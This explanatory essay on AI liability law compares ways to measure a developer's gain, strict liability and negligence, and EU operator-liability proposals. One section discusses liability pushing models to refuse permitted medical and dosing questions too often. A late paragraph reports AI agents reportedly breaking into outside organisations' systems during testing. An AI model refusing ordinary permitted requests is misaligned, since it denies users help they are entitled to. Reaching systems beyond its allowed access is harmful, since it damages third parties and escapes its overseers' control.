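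Economists have a standard way to divide such a total, called the Shapley value. It averages what each contribution adds over every order in which the contributions could have arrived. The textbooks add nothing if they come first and $10 million if they come second, so their share is $5 million. This is easy with two sources of data, but with a million, nobody can retrain a large model for every possible combination, and the court would have to choose between experts' approximations.

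### Gain compared with what?

A gain is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, so the court needs a baseline. In the running example, the company gained $4 million compared with selling the product with its safeguard and $100 million compared with not selling it at all.

Time makes the choice harder. Suppose a company skips a safety test that would have cost $1 million and delayed a new model by three months, and earns $25 million from the model in those months. If its customers would have waited, the company gained the $1 million plus whatever it made from receiving the $25 million three months earlier. If a newer model would have replaced this one on the same date either way, the company gained three extra months of sales, for a total of $26 million. The early release might also have won customers who would otherwise have signed long contracts with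 a rival, and that gain could last for years. A court can infer very little from the test's price about which of these happened.

Competition can also move the gain to someone else. Suppose every developer skips the same $4 million safeguard and price competition passes the whole saving on to customers. No developer is richer than if all of them had bought the safeguard, but a developer that bought it alone would have been $4 million poorer. A court interested in deterrence should use the second comparison, because each developer decides whether to buy the safeguard while taking its rivals' behaviour as given.

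AI companies face this kind of pressure. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Dina lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons for OpenAI's recent growth. A developer that saves money by being careless may therefore pass some of the savings on to its customers.

### What users gain

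Economists call the customers' part consumer surplus. It is the difference between the most that people would pay for something and what they do pay. Someone who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $30. Free users can have a large surplus even if the company earns no revenue from them.

In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated the total value of generative AI to American consumers. They asked people how much someone would have to pay them to give it up for a month. The average answer was $98, which, multiplied by 82 million users and 12 months, gives about $97 billion for 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together earned roughly $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the annual value to American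 consumers at $172 billion by early 2026.

These figures give a useful sense of scale, but a court couldn't divide them among developers. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The question was also about going without all generative AI, whereas a user who lost only ChatGPT could quickly switch to Claude or Gemini. The surplus due to any single company is therefore much smaller than its share of users suggests.

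Another method is to measure the time people save. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming used a survey of American workers and found that those who used generative AI saved an average of 5.4% of their working hours. This method captures benefits at work that a question about personal use might miss, but it doesn't show who receives them. A worker who finishes early may go home, or may be given more work, which benefits the employer.

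*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus, gives the best-known estimate of how little of an innovation's value innovators keep. Nordhaus compared productivity growth in American business from 1948 to 2001 with profits above the normal return on capital. He estimated that innovators at first captured about 7% of the value of their innovations and that competition eroded this advantage by about 20% a year. Over the life of an innovation, he estimated, they kept 2.2%, and nearly all the rest went to consumers. This is an average across the economy over half a century, so an AI developer might keep more if it has few competitors or less if it competes with free models.

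Suppose the figure holds for an AI product worth $1 billion to society, so the developer keeps $22 million. If the product causes $50 million of harm, the developer's entire gain would cover less than half of it, even though the total benefit to others far exceeds the harm. A rule that reaches only the developer would leave about 98% of the benefit untouched.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. Taking a developer's gain can still affect whether it cuts corners, however much its users benefit, because it bases that decision on its own gain. But if the purpose is to make the people who enjoy AI share the cost of its accidents, the 2.2% is a serious problem. A court can't solve it by measuring more carefully, because most users hold their surplus as saved time or better work, and none of it goes to the developer.

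### Avoided costs

Regulators who need a number often settle for something narrower than the full gain. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a computer model called BEN to estimate what a polluter saved by complying late or not at all. Suppose an AI company had to spend $10 million on safety tests on 1 January 2024, and pays a penalty on 1 January 2027. It pays tax at 25% and earns 10% a year on its capital. Ignoring inflation, the calculation has four steps:

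1. Find the cost of complying on time, after tax. The company could have deducted the $10 million from its taxable income, so the tests would have cost it $7.5 million.
2. Find the cost of what the company actually did, valued at the same date. If it never ran the tests, this is zero. If it ran them three years late, it is $7.5 million discounted by 10% a year, or about $5.6 million.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The company gained $7.5 million by never testing, or about $1.9 million by testing late.
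4. Add the return on that money up to the date of the penalty. The result is about $10 million for never testing and $2.5 million for testing late.

The EPA then normally adds an amount for the seriousness of the violation, so that the polluter ends up worse off than a company that obeyed the law.

The method works for a company that has never made a profit. OpenAI, for example, may currently owe little tax, which would make the deduction in the first step worth less to it and its penalty higher. If the company in the example paid no tax, its penalty for never testing would be $13.3 million. Much of the evidence is price quotes and invoices, which are easier to check than a forecast of an AI company's earnings.

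BEN needs a definite requirement, though, because a particular test that developers must commission has a market price and a general duty to take reasonable care doesn't. Like the saved-cost measure in the emissions example, the basic calculation also leaves out additional sales. In the three-month delay example, it would give a gain of about $1 million and omit the $25 million that was probably the reason for skipping the test.

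### A percentage of turnover

The European Union's AI Act ties its largest fines to worldwide annual revenue rather than profit. Regulators can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of revenue, whichever is higher, for practices that the Act bans outright, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. They can fine developers of general-purpose models that break the rules up to €15 million or 3%, again whichever is higher.

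Revenue is easier to establish than profit, but companies still have some choice in how they count it. Dina notes that Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If the two companies sold the same amount through such partners, Anthropic could face a higher maximum fine.

The Act also uses turnover from the previous financial year, which can be badly out of date. Anthropic had revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion a year later. Three percent of annual revenue would be $168 million at the earlier rate and about $2 billion at the later one. OpenAI told investors that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of September, but multiplying its third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion.

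A more basic objection is that turnover has little to do with what a company gained from breaking the law. A developer with $10 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of $300 million whether it saved $1 million or $1 billion by breaking the law. Using a percentage of turnover serves the sensible aim of making fines noticeable to companies of different sizes, but it is closer to measuring what a company can afford than what it gained.

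### A hypothetical licence fee

A court can charge what a licence would have cost, such as the $2 million in the photo archive example, instead of calculating profit. Accidents have no such market price, and English law would be another obstacle.

In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), the UK Supreme Court allowed this kind of award for breach of contract only when the claimant had in effect lost a valuable asset, such as a right to control the use of land or intellectual property. A pedestrian's safety isn't an asset of that kind.

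Sher would still imagine a bargain, treating every wrongful injury as a forced purchase and damages plus half the extra profit as an approximation of the price the victim could have negotiated. When the extra profit is hard to determine, Sher suggests increasing the damages by the company's net profit margin. For a company with a 15% margin, a $60 million loss would lead to an award of $69 million. But Anthropic has a 15% margin only after adjustments. Its net margin is far below zero, so its victims would get nothing extra. The margin also averages over everything the company sells, including products that never hurt anyone.

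### A share of the company

Clearview AI sells face recognition to police forces and built its database by collecting billions of photographs from the internet. People whose faces were in the database sued under privacy laws, including an Illinois statute that allows damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Clearview couldn't have paid close to that for so many people. The settlement instead gave the victims a claim to 23% of the company, worth about $52 million at its January 2024 valuation of $225 million. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman gave it final approval in March 2025.

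The victims would receive money if Clearview sold shares to the public or another company bought it. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could demand 17% of Clearview's revenue for the period between the approval and September 2027, or sell the victims' claim to an investor.

This solves two of the problems with company value. The court doesn't have to decide what the company is worth, because the value of the victims' stake rises and falls with it, and a company without cash can still pay. But the parties negotiated the 23% based on what Clearview could offer, not on its gain or the victims' losses. More than 20 state attorneys general objected to the deal, partly because victims would profit from the continued success of a business that they say invaded their privacy. If Clearview failed, the victims could get nothing.

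### One accident under each measure

A hypothetical AI firm has an operating loss of $400 million, but its value has risen by $20 billion. Its revenue, used for the turnover measure, is $1 billion. The firm skipped $10 million of safety spending, and its product gives users a surplus of $5 billion. An accident then causes $50 million of harm.

| Measure | Bill |
|---|---|
| The victims' loss | $50 million |
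| Operating profit | Nothing |
| Rise in company value | $20 billion |
| Avoided safety spending, before tax and interest | $10 million |
| 3% of turnover | Up to $30 million |
| Damages plus half of any extra profit | $50 million |
| A 23% share, as in the Clearview settlement | At least $4.6 billion |
| The users' surplus | $5 billion, none of which the firm holds |

The table leaves out a licence fee because there is no market to take one from. Sher's formula adds nothing to ordinary damages if the extra profit is the $10 million saving, because the saving is smaller than the harm. If a court treated the $20 billion as the extra profit, the formula would give just over $10 billion.

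The firm could pay $50 million with its investors' money. To pay $20 billion, it would probably have to issue so many new shares that the existing ones lost most of their value, and the value the court was trying to take would fall as soon as investors heard about the judgment. Awarding the victims a stake in the company would avoid this. Because the firm is worth at least $20 billion, a 0.25% stake would be enough to cover the victims' $50 million, but the payment would then depend on their loss again.

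Of the measures based on gain, only the $10 million saved by skipping the tests comes directly from what the firm failed to do. Paying that amount would leave the victims $40 million short, and requiring the firm to pay it only after an accident would deter too little, for the reasons given earlier. The saving also doesn't establish that the firm was careless. Under the Hand formula, spending $10 million to prevent a $50 million accident is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 20 percentage points. If the tests would have lowered it by 5 points, they would have prevented $2.5 million of expected harm, so skipping them to save $10 million would not have been negligent.

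## Benefits the company does not keep

Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2% of the value of their innovations. That makes it hard to charge a developer for the benefits of AI, and it also supports an argument for charging less when AI causes harm. A developer that collects a small part of its product's value but pays for all of the harm may withdraw a product that does far more good than harm.

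Lawyers already disagreed about this in the 1880s. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English case that Ramakrishnan cites, sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack. The judge reasoned that if a machine doesn't earn its owner enough to pay for the damage it causes, "it is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". A year later the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the public generally profits from individual activity, so the law has no reason to put all the hazards of that activity on the person who acts (quoted in Hylton 2024, *Tort Theory and the Restatement, in Retrospect*). The judge's argument works only if the owner's earnings reflect everything the machine is worth to other people.

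### Weighing harm to others against benefit to others

The law professor Keith Hylton has developed this idea into a way of choosing between liability rules, set out most fully in *Duty in Tort Law* (2006). Suppose a company earns *b* from an activity after paying its own costs, including the cost of reasonable care. The activity also gives other people a benefit of *e* and causes them an expected harm of *h*. Society gains from it if

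*b* + *e* − *h* > 0

A strictly liable company goes ahead if its own benefit, *b*, exceeds the harm, *h*, because it pays for the harm and receives nothing for the benefit to others, *e*. A careful company under negligence ignores both the harm and the benefit to others, so it goes ahead if *b* is positive. Strict liability therefore leads to the right decision when *e* is zero, and negligence does when *e* equals *h*. Between those values, strict liability charges the company *e* too much and negligence charges it *h* − *e* too little. As a rough guide, strict liability comes closer to the right charge when *e* is less than half of *h*.

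In Hylton's example, someone who keeps a lion in the backyard exposes the neighbours to a danger far greater than any pleasure they get from seeing it, so the law imposes strict liability. Some courts apply negligence to zoos, which keep the same animals but benefit the public. When the benefits to others greatly exceed the harm, Hylton thinks it can be best to impose no duty of care at all. This works like a subsidy because it saves the company the cost of precautions, but it is wasteful if those precautions would prevent more harm than they cost. In the running example, removing the duty would save the company $4 million and expose the public to another $4.8 million of expected harm.

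Hylton's *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008) also compares the risks that people impose on each other. Drivers endanger one another about equally, so strict liability would mostly move money back and forth between them. Bystanders pose no such risk to an AI developer, so a developer has to base its case for fault-based liability on the benefits it provides to others.

American courts now have less room to consider those benefits when they decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The 1977 Restatement listed the activity's value to the community as a factor. The current Restatement omits that factor, as Simons (2009) discusses, although it exempts activities in common usage.

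### When a model refuses too often

Ramakrishnan thinks the argument is especially strong for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents, because a technology with so many uses is likely to benefit many people who don't pay for it. For example, if a chatbot that helps doctors suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis and the patient dies, strict liability would make the developer pay even if nobody had been careless. The developer might then withdraw the feature, although its correct suggestions help other patients.

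Questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine are another example. Developers can train a model to answer them freely or to refuse most of them. Someone might use an answer to harm themselves, and under strict liability the developer would pay for that injury while earning little from the useful answers. It would therefore have a reason to make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, it would pay only if answering was unreasonable. In the Hand formula, refusing is a precaution, and its burden includes what everyone else loses when the model won't answer.

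The same incentives could affect which products a company sells. Ramakrishnan expects a public chatbot to create more liability than an equally profitable service for businesses, because some of its users have mental-health problems. Strict liability would therefore push developers towards business customers.

Ramakrishnan's evidence that liability can drive out useful products comes from vaccines. After American legislators shielded manufacturers from liability, research revived and several new vaccines reached the market. The evidence for AI is thinner. In its published principles for its Claude models, Anthropic warns against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". This shows that a developer has thought about the problem, but it is not evidence of how much useful advice liability suppresses.

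Negligence law can also make companies too cautious, because courts make mistakes and even a successful defence is expensive. Ramakrishnan points out that judges can limit this by dismissing weak claims early or by ruling that a defendant had no duty of care. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers hold driving licences.

Courts may not properly count the benefits to users. *The Domain of Torts* (Stein, 2017) argues that courts don't let people excuse a one-sided risk by pointing to a purely private gain, however large. If so, a developer would have to show that its model's answers help the public, not just that they sell subscriptions. Courts also rarely judge a whole activity, so a jury might well consider whether a model should have refused one question about a medicine, but probably not whether the company should have launched a health chatbot.

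A negligence rule lets a careful company ignore the harm it still causes as well as the benefits it does not keep, which limits the argument for negligence. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* adds that negligence gives people too little reason to choose safer alternatives, such as a poodle instead of a rottweiler.

### Paying for the benefits separately

In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) replies that the law should keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. Suppose each job by a blasting company causes $5,000 of harm and gives third parties $1,000 of benefits. The company should pay a net $4,000 per job. It would pay $5,000 under strict liability alone and nothing under negligence, but strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy would charge it the right amount. Negligence would lead the company to do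 the right number of jobs only if the benefits to third parties equalled the harm.

Shavell also values strict liability because it rewards precautions that a court might not notice or be able to assess. Negligence gives a company no reason to take those precautions, however much its work benefits the public.

Weil similarly proposes grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could calculate such subsidies for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. Even a developer with a large research grant would still save money whenever its model refused a request that might lead to a claim, because it would keep the grant either way. To change that incentive, the subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and Ramakrishnan thinks legislatures are unlikely to create such a scheme,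 or to run it well if they did.

Weil's proposal is more targeted than a general grant, since a government could favour medical AI over marketing tools. But a grant for medical AI wouldn't reward a company when its model answers a question about doses instead of refusing it. A health service could reward this more directly by paying for each useful answer, but it would have to judge which answers were useful.

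### One feature under each rule

Suppose a chatbot feature that answers medical questions earns the company $1 million a year and gives users another $10 million of value that they don't pay for. Each year it has a 10% chance of causing $30 million of harm, so the expected harm is $3 million, and only withdrawing the feature would reduce it. Society gains a net $8 million a year from the feature. If users gained only $1 million, society would lose $1 million a year.

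The table shows how much better or worse off the company expects to be if it offers the feature.

| Rule | Users gain $10 million, so it should offer the feature | Users gain $1 million, so it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if courts compare the feature's total benefits with its harm | +$1 million: offers | −$2 million: withdraws |
| Negligence, if courts look only at precautions within the feature | +$1 million: offers | +$1 million: offers |
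| Strict liability | −$2 million: withdraws | −$2 million: withdraws |
| Strict liability, with a subsidy equal to the users' gain if it offers the feature | +$8 million: offers | −$1 million: withdraws |
| Strict liability, with the same subsidy whether or not it offers the feature | −$2 million: withdraws | −$2 million: withdraws |
| Disgorgement of the year's profit after an accident, without a fault requirement | +$0.9 million: offers | +$0.9 million: offers |

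Negligence and the targeted subsidy can both produce the right decision, and they require the same information. A court must decide whether users gain more than $2 million, because only then do the total benefits exceed the harm. A subsidy must also exceed $2 million to keep the feature available. Neither a court nor a government agency needs a precise estimate of the users' gain in this example, but both could struggle if it were close to $2 million. The two approaches differ mainly in who bears the harm. Under negligence, the victims bear $3 million in expected losses so that users can gain $10 million. Under strict liability with a subsidy, the company compensates the victims and taxpayers fund the subsidy.

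Disgorgement again works like a 10% tax on profit, so the company would offer the feature even if users gained nothing. Cooter and Porat proposed in 2015 that the profit be divided by the chance of an accident, here 10%, which would raise the award to $10 million. Without a fault requirement, the company would then expect to keep no profit from either version, so it would have no reason to offer even the one that helps users.

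*Torts and Restitution* (Cooter and Porat 2019) rejects disgorgement without fault for a related reason. In its example, a doctor could spend $200 on tests to avert $100 of expected harm. If the doctor had to give up everything saved by skipping the tests, adjusted for the probability of harm, the doctor would run them even though they cost twice what they are worth. With a fault requirement, the doctor could skip the tests and owe nothing. In the table, a fault requirement would likewise make the $10 million award work, provided the court compared the feature's total benefits with its harm and set the award slightly above $10 million.

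### Could the company charge its users more?

Under strict liability, the company drops the valuable feature only because it can't collect another $2 million from the people who gain $10 million from it. If it could raise prices enough to collect that amount without losing many customers, it would pay for the harm and keep offering the feature.

In *Liability Externalities and the Law* (2006), Hylton makes this objection to an earlier proposal by Cooter and Porat to reduce doctors' liability because their work benefits others. Hylton argues that patients know what treatment is worth to them, and sees no evidence that their demand fails to reflect this. Food also keeps people alive and able to support others, but few people would conclude that grocers should pay less for the harm they cause.

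Shavell explains why companies sometimes can't capture the full benefit of their activities through prices. A railway doesn't know how much each traveller values each journey, so it can't set fares to match, and a new line may benefit a town by more than it earns the railway. Chatbot companies often have the same problem. Many users pay nothing, others pay a flat monthly fee, and a company that raises its prices may lose users to a competitor. Some benefits also go to people who never use the chatbot, such as a relative whose illness a user recognises in time.

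The argument for lower liability is therefore strongest for free, general-purpose chatbots and for benefits to people who aren't customers. It is weaker for Ramakrishnan's diagnostic tool if hospitals buy it, because the developer can negotiate a price that covers its expected liability.

### Why benefactors usually go unpaid

Cooter and Porat ask more broadly why people who must pay for harming strangers can't charge strangers for benefits. They imagine a builder who can create a garden for 15. It would raise the value of the builder's own house by 10 and that of five neighbouring houses by 2 each. The garden would be worth 20 in total, but the builder would lose 5 by creating it, and each neighbour hopes that somebody else will pay.

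Cooter and Porat describe eight possible rules, four for harms and four for benefits. The most relevant ones here depend on whether the person acted reasonably:

| | The person bears or receives the full effect on others | The person only has to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable harm | Pays the victim's loss, as in ordinary negligence | Pays what they gained by being careless, adjusted for the probability of harm |
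| Reasonable benefit | Receives the whole benefit to others, here 10 | Receives the others' share of the cost, here 7.5 |

A payment of either 10 or 7.5 would lead the builder to create the garden. A payment of 10 would also encourage a professional developer to look for other sites where a garden would be valuable. But the neighbours would lose any increase in value, so they would have no reason to add windows overlooking the garden. With a payment of 7.5, the neighbours would keep the increase, but the developer would have less reason to search for good sites.

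The law rarely allows either payment. Cooter and Porat's main explanation concerns bargaining. If a company needed permission from everyone it might endanger, one person could demand a huge payment and block the whole project, so courts let the company act and pay for harm afterwards. When people refuse to contribute to something useful, others may still pay for it, so free riding usually does less damage than blocking a project. Cooter and Porat also give some weight to the number of lawsuits that claims for these payments would create, but they don't think the law rarely allows them because benefits are harder to measure than harms.

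The law sometimes requires people to pay for benefits they did not request. For example, someone who spends $20 saving a stranger's $100 car from a flood can usually recover the $20. Cooter and Porat would extend payment to more benefactors, but only if bargaining is impractical, courts are unlikely to overvalue the benefit, and collecting the money costs less than the arrangement is worth. They also require that neither the state nor the market would otherwise provide the benefit, and that it not cause offsetting harm.

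Few AI companies would qualify. They already have contracts with their users, and billing millions of other people for small benefits would cost more than it raised. A feature that causes $3 million of harm also has the kind of offsetting effect that Cooter and Porat want to exclude. Their symmetry argument is a reason for courts to take external benefits seriously, but it doesn't show that the public owes AI developers money.

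A court could instead reduce the damages. In Cooter and Porat's model, as Hylton restates it, a company has the right incentives when

*m* − *qd* = *b* − *ph*

Here *m* is the company's reward, *q* is the chance that it must pay, *d* is the damages, *b* is now the total benefit to others before subtracting the price they pay, *p* is the chance of harm and *h* is the size of the harm. Damages should equal the harm if the price captures the whole benefit and the company pays whenever it causes harm, but should be lower if the benefit exceeds the reward. For the blasting company, an award of $4,000 would have the same effect as full damages with a $1,000 subsidy.

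Unlike a general grant, lower damages would change the company's decision about a particular feature, but the reduction would have to be large. A strictly liable company would offer the medical feature only if the award for a $30 million accident fell below $10 million, and the victims would bear the rest of the loss. Lower damages also weaken the incentive to take care, as happens when victims recover in only some accidents.

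### Separating dangerous answers from useful ones

The case for lower liability is weakest when a company can remove the danger without losing much of the benefit. Suppose 1% of the medical feature's answers cause $2.8 million of the $3 million in expected harm, and the company can cheaply identify and block them. Blocking them would cost the company $10,000 in revenue and users about $100,000 in value. Under strict liability, the company would block those answers, pay $200,000 for the remaining harm and keep $790,000. The public would still get 99% of the useful answers, without a subsidy or a court having to estimate their value.

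Strict liability also gives companies more reason to develop ways to separate misuse from legitimate use, because they pay for all misuse. OpenAI lets some users verify their identity to use its models for riskier cybersecurity work. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass certain questions to a less capable model. Neither approach requires the company to refuse everyone.

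Some harmful uses of a model are difficult to separate from beneficial ones. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The thief and an honest student might ask for the same lessons. If the developer can't tell them apart, making it pay for the theft gives it a reason to limit what the model teaches both of them.

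Legislatures could limit strict liability to exceptionally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens without human help. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary would often be unclear. A model that can attack critical infrastructure is plainly dangerous, but finding flaws in complicated software is useful to both attackers and defenders. Releasing such a model might prevent more attacks than it enables. This objection is serious for cybersecurity but much weaker for a capability that a developer can restrict to a few laboratories without taking anything useful from ordinary users.

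The argument is also no reason to limit liability for clear malfunctions. If a chatbot invents a lethal dose and presents it as safe, users lose nothing of value when liability discourages the mistake. Ramakrishnan would let juries infer carelessness from such a failure, and accepts that even strict liability for it could be compatible with concern for external benefits.

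## Making the party who benefits the one who pays

If a hospital's chatbot invents a dose that kills a patient, the family could sue the hospital, the software company that built the chatbot or the developer that trained the underlying model. Under benefit-based attribution, the liable party is the one whose interests the activity serves. Damages still depend on the family's loss, so a court needs to establish only that a party benefits, not how much, which avoids most of the measurement problems described earlier. The test is still difficult to apply because all three organisations benefit, as do most of the patients.

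### From a haystack to the Japanese car

George Bramwell, the judge in *Powell v. Fall*, held the traction engine's owner liable for the burnt haystack even though the owner had taken all reasonable care. In an 1862 case about smoke from burning bricks, Bramwell had already explained why a machine's earnings should cover the damage it does. A railway that owned the woods beside its line would run a train only if the train earned more than the trees burnt by its sparks were worth. If other people own the woods, making the railway pay for the burnt trees leads it to the same decision.

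English judges soon limited the idea. In 1908 the Court of Appeal refused to apply strict liability to a London bus that skidded on a greasy road and injured a passenger, although the company ran its buses for profit. Courts usually required proof of negligence against railways too, because Parliament had authorised their locomotives. Parliament later made railways pay for burnt crops without such proof, at first up to £100. In *Railway Sparks*, Wilde discusses whether strict liability would encourage farmers to plant right beside the track, since they would be paid whether their crops reached the market or burned. The railway profits from the trains, but a farmer might prevent the fire more cheaply by planting elsewhere.

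Benefit has had a more lasting influence on employment law. An employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and supervised them. Lawyers call this vicarious liability and often justify it on the ground that employees work for the employer's benefit and under its direction. The rule still requires the employee to have been at fault, and it doesn't apply when the employee goes off on a "frolic", an excursion unrelated to the job.

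French scholars turned the idea into a general theory in the 1890s. Workers hurt by machines had to prove that their employer was at fault, and often nobody was. Raymond Saleilles and Louis Josserand argued that liability should depend on risk instead. One version, *risque-profit*, holds that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its burdens. In 1896 France's highest civil court held a tugboat's owner liable for an explosion that killed a mechanic, even though the cause was a hidden manufacturing flaw. Two years later a statute gave injured workers fixed payments without requiring them to prove fault.

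Profit was a less useful basis for liability outside the factory, since a private motorist earns nothing by driving for pleasure. A rival version, *risque créé*, therefore made people liable for the risks they create, whether or not they profit. French courts also came to rely on who had control. In 1941 the highest court held that a car's owner was not liable when a thief driving the stolen car killed a postman, because the thief had taken over its use, direction and control.

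Japan's Automobile Liability Security Act of 1955 makes anyone who puts a car into operation for their own benefit liable for resulting deaths and injuries, unless they prove that they and the driver took due care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect. Courts identify this person by asking who controls the car's operation and who benefits from it. In 1971 the Supreme Court held a car rental company liable for a customer's accident because it earned a fee and kept some control through the rental terms. In 2018 a government study group recommended keeping the rule for cars that mostly drive themselves and making it easier for insurers to recover money from manufacturers.

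### Two arguments from fairness

Bramwell's argument was mainly economic, but the legal philosopher Tony Honoré offered a moral one in *Responsibility and Luck* (1988). He argued that people who act are in effect betting on how things will turn out. A company whose new product succeeds keeps the profit, even if much of the success was luck, so it can't fairly refuse the losses when its luck is bad. Honoré thought this was fair only if people who have to make such bets can expect to win more than they lose over time.

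But a company collects only part of the winnings. If innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, as Nordhaus estimated, and losses should be shared in proportion to winnings, then users should bear nearly all the losses. A defender of Honoré could reply that the company, unlike its users, decided to release the product and how safe to make it. That is a good reason to make the company pay, but it depends on the company's choices rather than its gain.

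The law professor Gregory Keating defends enterprise liability, under which a business pays for the accidents typical of its activity. He argues in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (1997) that negligence law leaves a few unlucky people to bear the cost of activities that benefit many others. A business can spread that cost among its customers and investors. In the running example, the accidents that still happen after the company buys its $4 million safeguard cost an average of $1.2 million a year. With a million customers, that is $1.20 each. Under negligence, the victims of a single accident would bear $60 million between them.

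Keating's argument gives a reason for moving the cost from the victims to an enterprise, but not for choosing which one. The hospital, the software company and the developer could each cover the cost by raising their prices a little. The argument also works best for large companies, because a start-up with 200 customers would have to charge each of them another $6,000 a year.

### Europe's search for an operator

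European lawmakers have come closest to applying this idea to AI. Their starting point was *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent experts appointed by the European Commission.

The experts discussed whether the owner or the producer of a self-driving car should be strictly liable. Human error used to cause most crashes, but malfunctioning technology will cause most future ones, and the producer is better able to prevent malfunctions. But the owner decides when and where the car goes and benefits directly from its use. If the producer had to buy the insurance, owners would pay for it through higher prices anyway. The experts decided to make the "operator" strictly liable, meaning the person who controls the risk of the technology's operation and benefits from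 that operation.

A self-driving car can have two operators. Someone who uses the car to go shopping is its frontend operator, and the company that keeps updating its maps and software is its backend operator. Both benefit from the car, and the company may earn money from data, usage fees or the original sale. The experts would hold the operator with more control liable. They rejected benefit as the deciding factor because it is often very hard to quantify, so nobody could be sure in advance who would have to pay.

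The experts wanted strict liability mainly for machines that move around in public, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots. They thought it might not suit surgical robots, since patients can already rely on their contracts. When a business uses AI in place of human staff, they wanted the business to be liable for the AI as an employer is for employees. A court would compare the AI's performance with that of human staff or, once AI outperforms them, with that of comparable systems on the market.

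The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), adopted by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions, put the concept of the operator into a draft law. It defined a frontend operator as someone who had some control over the system's risk and benefited from its operation, but its definition of a backend operator mentioned only control. Operators of listed high-risk systems would be strictly liable. Other operators would be liable unless they proved that they weren't at fault.

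Victims could claim the full amount from any operator, which could then recover part of it from the others according to how much control each had over the risk. Suppose a delivery company pays €1 million after its robot injures someone, and a software provider had 70% of the control. The delivery company could recover €700,000 from the provider, even if the delivery company earned nearly all the money from the robot.

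The draft also capped strict liability for a single accident at €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. If four people in one accident each suffered €1 million in losses from their injuries, they would get €500,000 each. A company facing a $60 million accident would owe only a small part of it, so these rules alone would give it little reason to buy a $4 million safeguard. Victims could still bring claims under contract or product liability law.

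In 2022 the Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed an AI Liability Directive that kept the requirement of fault but would have helped victims by making companies disclose evidence and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on AI risks, wanted strict liability for general-purpose AI instead. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) argued that victims can't be expected to prove fault in systems that even machine learning experts struggle to explain. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

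The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers products marketed after that date, including software and AI. The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect without proof of fault, whether or not it benefits most. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand must pay for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A manufacturer can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while it controls the software, as Januschewsky explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government still hadn't sent its parliament a bill to implement the directive.

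*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, criticises the new directive for still requiring proof that a product was unsafe. Bertolini would instead make a single operator strictly liable for each high-risk system, the operator being whoever controls the system and benefits economically from its use. Victims would know whom to sue, and the operator could recover money from other companies later. Bertolini also reports that there is no evidence that product liability has made companies invest more in safety, whereas safety regulation and reputation do matter. The study's case for operator liability therefore rests more on compensation and lower legal costs than on preventing accidents.

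Another gap is harm caused by a model before it goes on the market, which product liability is poorly suited to cover. In recent incidents, AI agents have reportedly got into outside organisations' systems during testing (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). An operator rule would fit such cases much better, because a developer testing its own agent both controls the test and benefits from it.

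Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability act in October 2026, and one Green member wanted it to cover testing and development. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough, as Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). Some of those calling for change want to bring back the withdrawn directive, which would help victims prove fault but wouldn't make operators strictly liable.

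### The party who can prevent the harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi proposed making the "cheapest cost avoider" pay for an accident. This is the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost, regardless of how much it gains from the activity. The aim is for whoever pays to be able to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of prevention and act on the result.

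The American case *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) shows how this can conflict with enterprise liability. A drunken Coast Guard sailor, returning to his ship while it was under repair in a floating dry dock, opened some valves on the dock wall. Water rushed in, the ship fell against the wall and the dock partly sank. Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable because an enterprise should bear the accidents characteristic of its activities. But he doubted that holding the government liable would make accidents less likely. If the dock's owner had to bear the loss, it might put locks on the valves.

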